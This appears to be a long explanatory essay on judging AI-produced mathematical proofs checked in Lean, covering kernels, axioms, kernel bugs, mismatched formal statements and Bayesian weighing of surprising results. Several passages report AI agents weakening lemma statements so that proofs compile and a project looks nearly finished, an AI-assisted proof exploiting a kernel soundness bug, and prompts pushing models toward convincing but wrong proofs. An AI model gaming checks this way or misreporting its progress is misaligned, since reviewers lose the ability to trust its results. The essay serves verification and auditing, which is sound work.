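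None of these figures measures how often the model is right when it tries a problem. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. If each of the 372 families answers one problem, the published results cover about 9 per cent of the problems. This isn't a success rate, because OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results, and some published proofs may be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders work out how the model's success varies with the kind of problem.

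A better estimate would start with a random sample of the manuscripts that have no proof in Lean. Experts would check every manuscript in the sample to the same standard and record fatal and repairable errors separately. They would still miss some errors, but two independent reviewers can estimate how many by comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so the second reviewer's 15 are probably about half of a total of 30. Together they found 25, so both missed about five. The true number is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, and some are harder for everyone.

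## Checking the steps with a proof assistant, and checking what was proved

Several experts can read a written proof and all miss the same gap, because ordinary language lets an author leave steps out. A proof assistant such as Lean removes nearly all doubt about the steps. But its kernel checks the proof of a theorem stated in Lean's own language, and people still have to decide whether that is the theorem they had in mind.

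### What the kernel checks

Here is a complete Lean proof:

```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) (f : A → B) (g : B → C) (a : A) : C := g (f a)
```

Everything before ":=" is the formal statement. It takes any three statements A, B and C, a proof f that A implies B, a proof g that B implies C, and a proof a of A, and it claims C. The proof comes after ":=". Lean treats a proof that A implies B as a function that turns a proof of A into a proof of B, so the kernel can check "g (f a)" piece by piece:

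1. f needs a proof of A, and a is one, so "f a" is a proof of B.
2. g needs a proof of B, and "f a" is one, so "g (f a)" is a proof of C.
3. The statement claims C, so the proof fits it.

Writing "f (g a)" would give an error, because g takes a proof of B and a is a proof of A. The kernel has other rules, such as those for calculation and induction, but checking even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would consist of a great many small checks like this one.

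Hardly anyone writes long proofs this way. People and AI models mostly give Lean commands, called tactics, such as "simplify this", which a large part of Lean turns into a finished proof for the kernel to check. Subramanian's *Lean* (2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. If a bug in a tactic or a bad guess by a model produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, so the prover's track record doesn't matter.

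### Axioms and "sorry"

The kernel checks that a conclusion follows from what the file assumes, and a file can assume anything. An axiom is a statement that a file asserts without proof. Take the earlier false premise that every odd number above 1 is prime. Lean accepts the inference that 9 is prime if somebody declares the premise as an axiom:

```
axiom odd_prime : ∀ n : ℕ, n > 1 → n % 2 = 1 → Nat.Prime n
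theorem nine_prime : Nat.Prime 9 := odd_prime 9 (by decide) (by decide)
```

The first line asserts that every odd natural number above 1 is prime. The second applies this to 9 and has Lean check that 9 is odd and above 1. Lean reports no error. The command "#print axioms nine_prime" can reveal the false assumption, because it lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. The list would include odd_prime.

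"Sorry" is a placeholder for a missing proof. A file that states 2 + 2 = 5 and gives "sorry" as the proof compiles with only a warning. This lets an author outline a long argument by stating all the lemmas first and proving them later. "Sorry" uses an axiom called sorryAx that proves anything, so the same command exposes the placeholder even when it is in a distant file. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a lemma in one Lean project whose statement matched the published version, but whose proof depended on an unfinished proof elsewhere.

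Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second makes equivalent objects equal once they are grouped together, as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. The third allows a proof to choose an element from any nonempty collection. If a theorem depends only on these three axioms, its proof has no hidden premises.

### Bugs in the kernel

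The kernel is itself a program, and in July 2026 a bug let it accept a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), recounts that Ramana Kumar produced the proof with the help of AI and published it. The proof contained no "sorry", but it exploited a missing check on an unusual kind of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, from which every statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of that report.

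Lean users guard against such bugs by running other kernels, written by different people in different programming languages. The best known, nanoda, had also accepted the false proof, in a version about a week old, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. De Moura concluded that independent kernels are still a safeguard, because the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. This is reasonable. Two bugs seldom coincide by accident, though a prover that searched for proofs both kernels accept might find a matching pair. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

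De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes a stronger safeguard, a kernel called con-leche with a proof that whatever it accepts is true in a model built from ordinary set theory. So if set theory is consistent, con-leche can never accept a proof of False. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner.

This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. The proof also doesn't cover the software that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from bugs in that software, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The same bug is unlikely to occur in both languages' software.

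In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. He also reports a brief spike in 2026 in bugs found in the official kernel and other Lean kernels, as AI models became good at finding them. A judge should therefore give little weight to an old check by a single kernel, especially if the proof came from a system under pressure to succeed.

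### How volunteers checked the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a demanding test of these safeguards because nobody could read its 17 million lines. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published a guide to such claims in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists his four questions, which are whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

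The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof had passed on all four. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics in Lean, and Alpöge's code builds directly on it alone. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published detailed logs in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The work went roughly as follows:

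1. Compile the code. All 175,187 files compiled without errors. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, in case somebody had altered a definition in the library.
2. List the axioms. The Riemann hypothesis and the four other main theorems depended only on the three standard ones.
3. Export the proof. Lean source files can run programs while they compile, so a malicious file might interfere with the checking. An export contains only definitions, statements and finished proofs, with nothing to run. This one took up 61.6 gigabytes, and dozens of people who compiled the code obtained the same file.
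4. Run several kernels on the export. Nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in just over three minutes on 64 threads. The official kernel and several others accepted it too.
5. Compare the statements. Volunteers wrote a separate "challenge" file that stated the Riemann hypothesis using only Mathlib, with "sorry" in place of a proof. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement.

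The last step matters because a theorem's name may not match what it states. Someone could define "RiemannHypothesis" as 1 + 1 = 2 and then prove it. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), one user recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain for verified Lean proofs, other members immediately thought of all sorts of ways to cheat it.

A few checks initially ended without a verdict, but none of them had found an error. Five files exceeded a time limit in another kernel, lean4lean, and passed when Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they didn't support one type of definition in it.

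Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which uses the same family of models that helped find the proof. Claude Code only ran the kernels, which are ordinary programs. If it had judged the proof itself, the shared models would have been a serious weakness. Other people also repeated the work on their own machines.

### One line that people had to read

A reader who wants to know what Alpöge proved still has to read Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, a single line of Lean that Sutherland reproduces. In words, if Riemann's zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The usual statement doesn't mention 1, because the zeta function has no value there. In Lean every function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives the zeta function a value at 1, and the definition excludes that case. Someone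 has to know both the mathematics and Lean's conventions to see that this extra condition is harmless.

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case for a reader checking what had been proved. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported on the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have altered it to suit the proof. Their project also used the same family of functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers, and that proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been wrong. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 only support it.

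Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero", according to Xataka. That seems fair for the Riemann hypothesis. The claim that Alpöge also proved the "generalised" Riemann hypothesis needs a little more care. His theorem covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function, but mathematicians have similar conjectures about much wider families of functions.

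### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean accepts this proof:

```
example : 3 / 2 = 1 := rfl
```

With "rfl", Lean calculates both sides and checks that they are the same. They are, because Lean treats plain 3 and 2 as natural numbers, and division of natural numbers drops the remainder. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) uses this to show how a model formalising "3/2 = 1.5" can go wrong. If the model doesn't specify fractions or real numbers, it may state and prove 3/2 = 1 instead. The paper uses the term "semantic hallucination" for a formal statement that passes the kernel but doesn't mean what its author intended.

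Another common slip is to change the order of "for every" and "there is", which can make a true statement false. For every whole number there is a larger one, but there is no whole number larger than all the rest. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, cite a case from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which Thomas Hales's team completed in 2014. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent. Within a large sphere of radius r, the formal theorem limits the filled share to π/√18 + c/r. The constant c was meant to be the same for all arrangements, but the formal version allowed a different c for each. Either version implies the conjecture, because c/r approaches zero as r grows, but the slip would mislead someone who wanted a single limit for all arrangements at a given radius.

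An AI system that struggles to prove a statement may change the statement. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, saw this happen repeatedly while their agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days. For example, two lemmas compiled even though their statements were weaker than intended. One was supposed to construct a certain quantum measurement, but an early version assumed that a suitable one existed. The other was supposed to find an object close to a given measurement, but its statement allowed a trivial object in an unrelated space.

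On 29 April, 114 of the project's 283 target statements were still not fully formalised, although only one "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, was visible. The project looked nearly complete because many missing steps had moved into assumptions. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose to ten before it fell to zero. One of the mathematicians behind the original theorem then audited the final statement. The work exposed mistakes in the published paper, including missing conditions and faulty error bounds, so comparing the formal and written versions can improve both.

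### OpenAI's ten results and their 218 definitions

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, most on problems that had been open for decades. Each came with a Lean proof that had no "sorry" and used only the standard axioms. Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of this code a person would have to read to learn what OpenAI had proved. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, about 379 times as much as the statements, which OpenAI had put in separate files totaling 55.6 kilobytes.

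This sounds like very little reading, but the statements were harder to assess than the one for the Riemann hypothesis. The 12 statement files contained 218 local definitions, meaning definitions that OpenAI's model had written for the occasion instead of taking them from Mathlib:

| Subject of the file | Local definitions |
|---|---|
| Arrangements of points on a sphere | 60 |
| Finding the closest point in a lattice | 40 |
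| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 22 |
| Colouring problems (Ramsey numbers) | 3 |
| A group that is not "sofic" | 3 |

The lattice file, for example, defined its own model of a computer and its own version of NP, a standard class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The significance of a theorem that a problem is hard depends on the definition of "hard" it uses. Some local definitions were probably unavoidable, since no library contains every concept. But many people have used and tested Mathlib's definitions, while hardly anyone had tested these. The project's records listed its review status as "agent-reviewed". By contrast, five mathematicians published their own account of OpenAI's unit distance result on the day the company announced it in May.

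### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The Connes file soon became controversial. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group (a set of operations, such as rotations, that one can combine and undo). Very different groups often have the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that different groups within a certain rigid class never do. OpenAI's model produced a claimed counterexample, an infinite family of different groups in this class that share one algebra.

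Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that the groups in OpenAI's construction were not in the class because they did not meet a requirement that every element except the identity have infinitely many conjugates. An element's conjugates are roughly versions of it as seen from elsewhere in the group. A mathematician at OpenAI published a rebuttal, and other commentators found an apparent error in the critique's mathematics. The critique also appeared to be machine-generated, and the institution it named seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right.

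Kallel and El Louadi took no position on the mathematics. They reported that the formal statement did include the disputed requirement, in its standard form, and that the disagreement was about whether certain lemmas applied to the groups OpenAI had used. They thought the kernel could not settle this.

The critique seems mistaken on this point. The theorem is that groups with certain properties exist. If the definitions of those properties are right, it doesn't matter which groups the proof uses, and the kernel would have rejected any use of a lemma whose conditions weren't met. At most, the critique could have shown that the groups described in the paper differed from those in the code.

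Their concern about the 22 local definitions is better founded. One requirement, called property (T), involves testing a group against all its representations, which are ways for the group to act on a space. Lean sorts objects into levels of size, and OpenAI's definition covered only spaces on the same level as the group. This looks harmless, because any larger representation can be cut down to a part that fits on that level and is enough to decide the test. But the kernel doesn't supply that argument, so someone who knows the subject has to notice the restriction and see why it makes no difference.

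The dispute soon became less important, when a mathematician named Zhou, with help from an OpenAI model, independently constructed two different groups in the class that have the same algebra, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The pair doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim about an infinite family, so people who need that claim still depend on OpenAI's proof and its definitions.

### What human reviewers found

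Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reviews of the ten results. The reviews came from a project they took part in. No confirmed error remained in any main result, but the reviews varied in depth, and three results had only one review. For a result on the volume of convex shapes, one reviewer found no error but asked for a major revision because the written proof was too compressed to verify.

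Later research supported some of the results in a different way. OpenAI had proved that a lattice problem is hard to solve even approximately, within a factor of n^(1/400), where n measures the size of the problem. The mathematician Song then proved that it remains hard for much looser approximations, up to a factor of almost n^(1/8). If both theorems use the same definitions, Song's implies OpenAI's. Song's result is evidence about the 40 local definitions as well as the proof, because a badly wrong definition would be less likely to lead to a conclusion that someone else reached separately.

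One objection to a lemma about quantum games came from a text-extraction error. A reviewer reported that the lemma had a condition the wrong way round. The paper's formula used a letter with a bar over it for the chance of failing a round, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer's copy referred to the chance of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, which may have had a counterexample. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

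When a reviewer's objection conflicts with a Lean proof of the same theorem, it makes sense to start by checking the objection against the original source, particularly if it depends on a sign or a single symbol. But an objection to the paper may be right even if the theorem is true, because the paper and the Lean code may use different arguments.

### A Lean proof that doesn't match its paper

One example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 the company announced a proof that these equations can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours and that the Lean version took another 17. De Moura said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*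 that the code had passed checks by members of the Lean community, who used kernels they had built themselves.

On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge published a study showing that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times. Hansen thought the code did contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two different proofs.

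If both sides are right, the theorem is as secure as before, but the Lean code no longer supports the paper's written argument. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code. Someone who wants to use a lemma from the paper, or learn why the equations break down, has to check the written argument by the slower methods in the previous section. A label such as "verified in Lean" on the first page doesn't distinguish between these uses.

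Readers also need to know which version of the Navier–Stokes problem the theorem solves, because the prize problem set by the Clay Mathematics Institute has several. OpenAI's proof concerns a fluid driven by a smooth outside force, but most people who mention the problem mean a fluid with no such force. The theorem doesn't show whether a fluid without that force can break down. The institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", so the version with a force may well qualify under its rules.

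### A theorem weaker than its headline

The argument over OpenAI's Yang–Mills result was about the announcement. Yang–Mills theory is part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. Another Clay prize is for proving that the theory exists as a precise mathematical object and has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI said in October that its model had proved the existence part. A committee of five physicists said they wanted to be convinced the 1,147-page proof was correct before releasing it. They later published the Lean code with an assessment, but not the written proof.

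Critics objected that OpenAI had proved existence only in a weak sense, which is not what the prize problem requires. A standard way to construct such a theory is to approximate it on finer and finer grids. A compactness argument can show that some of these approximations converge to a limit without showing much about its properties. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, explicitly excludes existence in this weak sense unless the proof also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap.

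This objection could be correct even if every line of the Lean proof is valid. A reader can test it by checking whether the formal statement includes the properties that Jaffe and Witten require. If they are missing, the theorem may still be an important step, but OpenAI was wrong to present it as the existence part of the prize problem.

### Whether the comparison needs a person

Computer scientists argued about the limits of formal checking long before AI could write proofs. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis claimed that mathematicians trust theorems because of a social process in which people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use them. They thought a long verification by computer could not earn the same trust because nobody can bear to read it. In 1988 James Fetzer added that a formal proof about a program can't show how a physical machine will behave, since it relates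 only formal objects to one another.

The Riemann hypothesis case is evidence against the first argument, at least as it applies to steps. Nobody has read the 17 million lines, yet mathematicians had good reason to accept the theorem within days. Their trust still depends on a social process, though a narrower one. Many people had read and used Mathlib's definition, and others had spent months looking for bugs in the kernels and writing competing ones. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the Clay institute's rules still require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it considers a prize. Reading the proof also matters for understanding it. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered "a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, 2026).

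Kallel and El Louadi apply Fetzer's argument to formal statements. Suppose someone wants a computer to prove that a formal statement captures an informal question. A formal proof can deal only with formal objects, so they must first translate the question into formal language and then find out whether that translation is faithful, which is the problem they started with. The regress ends only when someone judges that a formal statement means what people meant. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that this judgement cannot be mechanised even in principle.

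Because of the regress, nobody can formally prove that a Lean file matches a paper. But a language model, like a person, can read both and judge whether they match, and researchers can measure how often the model is right.

Venturim and colleagues did this with LeanTrail, a program that looks for the Lean version of each definition and theorem in a paper. A language model checks whether the statements match, and an ordinary program separately checks whether the proof depends on "sorry", so the model's mistakes can affect the matching but can't make an unfinished proof look finished. On 98 items from three papers, LeanTrail's results matched those of human annotators 91.8 per cent of the time using Gemini 3.8 Flash and 92.5 per cent using GPT-6 Sol.

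Despite their similar scores, the two models made different errors. When LeanTrail with Gemini reported that an item was fully formalised, it was wrong 17.9 per cent of the time. With GPT-6 Sol, it was never wrong in such reports, but it recognised only about half of the items that really were complete. GPT-6 Sol is therefore the safer choice for a judge who wants to avoid accepting false matches. But the test included only 23 partial matches, so its true rate of wrongly passing them could still be as high as 12 per cent. Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every favourable result.

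Yanahama and Sannai's tool, Lean Atlas, reduces how much a person has to read but does not evaluate any of it. It starts from a theorem's statement and collects every definition that could affect its meaning, and every definition those depend on. It ignores anything that appears only inside a proof, because the kernel has already checked the proof and nothing in it can change what the theorem claims. For one theorem about waves, this reduced 1,963 items to 5. In a cryptography project that consisted mostly of definitions, the average reduction was only 27 per cent. Lean Atlas would probably help little with OpenAI's August release, because OpenAI had already separated the statements and the difficulty lay in the remaining definitions.

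The comparison needs judgement, but machines with a known error rate can supply part of it. For an important theorem, it seems sensible to have a model look for mismatches and an expert read whatever remains. The expert is still necessary for new concepts, because the tools' error rates were measured on statements that people had already compared.

### A checklist for a theorem "checked in Lean"

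A judge can go through the following checks in order. People with the right software may already have published the results of the technical checks.

1. Write down the informal claim, using a source that the prover didn't write. For a prize problem, use the official description, and note which version of the problem the claim concerns.
2. Find the formal statement. If it uses a definition that was in Mathlib before the proof existed, as with the Riemann hypothesis, most of the work is done. If it uses local definitions, list them all, including those that other definitions depend on.
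3. Have someone who knows both the subject and Lean read the statement and the list. They should check the kinds of number, the order of "for every" and "there is", and any extra assumptions. They should also try the definitions on easy cases. A definition of "prime" should accept 7 and reject 9, and at least one object should satisfy the theorem's assumptions, since a theorem about objects that can't exist is true but useless.
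4. Compile the code with an unaltered copy of Mathlib. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks separately whether a project compiles and whether the proof is being checked, because a project can compile without including the file that matters.
5. List the axioms. If sorryAx is there, the proof is unfinished. If any other axiom appears besides the standard three, treat it as a premise and ask whether it is true.
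6. Export the proof and run at least two current kernels by different authors. If one rejects the proof, don't rely on the theorem until somebody has explained why. If one runs out of time or doesn't support a feature, use another.
7. Compare the theorem in the export with a separate copy of the statement that the prover didn't write, using a program made for the purpose.
8. Before using any lemma or explanation from the accompanying paper, find the matching part of the Lean code. If there isn't one, check that part of the paper as an ordinary written argument. OpenAI's three October withdrawals were all papers without Lean code.
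9. Read the announcement last and compare it with the formal statement. If it promises more than the statement contains, believe only the statement.

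## Deciding what to believe when a checked argument reaches an unexpected conclusion

A reader can check every step of an argument, find nothing wrong, and still think the conclusion is probably false. The reader then has to accept the conclusion or take its implausibility as a sign that a step, premise or definition is wrong. Suppose an argument starts from a = b, so that a² − b² = ab − b². It rewrites this as (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b), then cancels a − b from both sides to get a + b = b. If a and b are both 1, then 2 = 1. A reader would reject this even before noticing that cancelling a − b means dividing by zero. But someone who rejected every implausible conclusion could never learn anything surprising from a proof.

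Whether to believe the conclusion depends on how unlikely it was beforehand and how often the check passes false results. Bayes' rule combines these two probabilities.

### A 5 per cent prior and two checks

Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds that a claim is true by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In an invented example, a reader thinks a claim has a 5 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19, and a checker passes 90 per cent of true results and 10 per cent of false ones. A pass is nine times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the odds to 9 to 19, or a 32 per cent chance.

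Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such claims, 50 are true and 45 of those pass, but so do 95 of the 950 false ones. Of the 140 claims that pass, 95 are false, so the reader should still think the claim is probably false, even though the checker is right nine times out of ten.

If the checker instead passes only one false result in 10,000, the ratio is 9,000. The odds become 9,000 to 19, or 99.8 per cent, and it would be stubborn to go on rejecting the claim. The table gives the reader's confidence after a pass for other starting points:

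| Confidence before the check | Ratio of 9 | Ratio of 90 | Ratio of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 90% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 99.94% | over 99.99% |

Two readers who disagree about a claim will still disagree after a weak check of the argument for it. Their earlier opinions hardly matter after a strong check, unless one of them thought the claim almost impossible.

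### What the ratio has to include

The rate of false passes has to include every way a false claim could pass. For a Lean proof, these include a bug in the kernel, a false axiom, a formal statement that doesn't match the claim, and a mistaken report that the check succeeded. The most common of them largely determines the ratio. Suppose the software accepts only one false result in a million, but one false claim in 100 passes because the prover proved the wrong statement. If 90 per cent of true results pass, the ratio is about 90, and a reader who began at 5 per cent should be about 83 per cent confident. For the ratio to reach 9,000, no more than one false claim in 10,000 can pass by all these routes combined.

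The relevant rate is the one among false claims, which may be worse than the rate among formal statements in general. A false claim has no sound proof, so a system that keeps trying can succeed only by exploiting a bug, assuming something false or changing the statement. If a Lean proof has an implausible conclusion and current kernels accept it, nearly all the remaining doubt is about the statement, so time spent checking the definitions will usually be more useful than time spent checking the steps.

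The ratio for a written proof is much lower. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 passed 79 per cent of valid proofs and 27 per cent of invalid ones, a ratio of about three. At that ratio, a pass would raise a prior probability of 5 per cent to 13 per cent.

The ratio also depends on the chance that a true claim would get a proof that passes. Suppose a system finds a correct proof for 10 per cent of the true claims it tries, and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 1 per cent of the false ones. A convincing proof is then about 10 times as likely to appear for a true claim as for a false one. A system told to succeed may well write convincing wrong proofs more often. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi says the prompt behind the company's October results told the model to resolve each problem and present a full solution, even if the problem was open.

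Some experts already treat a Lean check as very strong evidence that a proof is correct. Henry Yuen spent a couple of years as a graduate student on a problem about quantum games that OpenAI's model solved in August. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he presumed the proof was correct because it had a Lean version, although he had not yet digested it.

### Nine-fourths instead of two

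The exponent of matrix multiplication is a good test case because many researchers expected a different answer. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two n-by-n matrices is a sum of n products, and there are n² entries, so the school method takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Using his method repeatedly on smaller and smaller blocks of a large matrix reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the number of multiplications falls from 1.07 billion to about 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

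The exponent, ω, is the lowest power of n that the number of operations can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because there are n² entries to write down. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives the best upper limit as 2.371177.

It was a folklore conjecture that ω = 2, but there seems to be no poll of how many researchers believed it. The specialist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he wanted the exponent to be 2, which doesn't show that he expected it to be. The value 9/4 became a natural candidate only in October 2026, when OpenAI's model proved that ω is at most 9/4, so hardly anyone could have picked it out in advance. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) then showed that no combination of that proof's ingredients could give a better bound. This was only weak evidence that 9/4 was the true value, because earlier methods had also reached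 limits that later methods passed.

On 24 November OpenAI published a 111-page proof that ω can't be lower. It is a proof by contradiction, which Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, describes roughly as follows:

1. Take the task of checking whether a list contains any repeats. A network of simple components can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbours.
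2. Measure the size of the network by counting its junctions and wires, where each junction handles at most three bits. Prove that networks for this task can't be smaller than a certain size.
3. Suppose that ω is below 9/4. This would provide algebraic identities for compressing many such networks, each with its own list, into one network that shares their table lookups.
4. Repeat the compression until the count falls below the minimum from the second step. That is impossible, so ω is at least 9/4.

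The paper also states that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 1,024 this is about 3 million, far below the 282 million that Strassen's algorithm uses, so no familiar algorithm comes close to violating this bound.

*OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that the Lean version covers circuits without division, whereas the paper allows division. Kasanmascheff reports that the exponent proved in Lean holds even with division, and that only the minimum for each size is missing from Lean. This disagreement hardly matters for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that circuits like these can be rewritten without division, and the extra operations don't change the exponent. But someone who wants to use the exact minimum for circuits with division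 has to rely on the written proof.

### A rival proof and an unnoticed theorem

In September the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had published a preprint that claimed to prove ω = 2, so the two results can't both be right. According to Kasanmascheff, the construction represents the matrix product as a limit of simpler formulas, then gets exact results by interpolation, which reconstructs a formula from its values.

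Suppose a judge at first thought the exponent was 12 times as likely to be 2 as 9/4. If a written proof multiplies the odds in favor of its conclusion by three, Zhi-Wei Sun's preprint makes 2 36 times as likely. A Lean proof of 9/4 that multiplies the odds by 9,000 then makes 9/4 250 times as likely as 2. The judge can therefore conclude, without having found the error, that the construction of an algorithm with exponent 2 contains one, just as people reject the proof that 2 = 1.

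Kasanmascheff reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the value of 2.25 for ω than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2. Researchers had struggled for decades to prove that natural tasks require large circuits. A claim can be quite plausible even when a proof of it is not, and that is a good reason to suspect the steps of a written proof.

Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that the paper implied a result more remarkable than its headline one. It implied a new minimum number of gates for checking a list with ordinary Boolean circuits, which are built from logic gates like those in a computer chip. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the minimum as n(log n)^a gates for some positive a. Earlier minimums for comparable tasks grew only in proportion to n. OpenAI had not announced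 this result, and nobody had asked the model for it.

In Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Zamir calls the paper confusing, long and badly written, but he is sure the circuit result is correct because it needs little mathematics beyond the part in Lean. He also now thinks a related question, P versus NP, is more likely to be settled. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. He said that if the chance of anyone ever settling it had been 1 per cent the day before, it might now be 5 per cent.

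### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had disproved this. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the model constructed sets of points with n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is about 10⁻³⁸. Even an ε this small is enough to disprove the conjecture, because it doesn't shrink as n grows.

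The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition names three variables, or their opposites, and requires at least one of the three to hold. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but under the hypothesis every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

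Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found a counterexample to the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and that the company checked it in Lean the next day. The new method takes roughly 2^(n/√log n) steps. Since √log n grows without limit, the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly slower running time that is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

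Experts had disagreed about the hypothesis beforehand. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Williams had long doubted it and felt vindicated, while Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose it, was surprised. If Williams had put the chance that it was false at 50 per cent and Paturi at 5 per cent, a written proof with a likelihood ratio of 9 would have raised those figures to 90 and 32 per cent. A Lean proof with a ratio of 9,000 would have raised both above 99 per cent.

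The disproof also contradicts less of the old belief than the headline suggests, because n/√log n is only slightly smaller than n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible and can support many of the same kinds of results. Under this hypothesis, no method solves 3-SAT in, for example, about 2^(n^0.99) steps. A judge should find out exactly how much of the old belief a conclusion contradicts before deciding that it is implausible.

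### Conclusions that anyone can test

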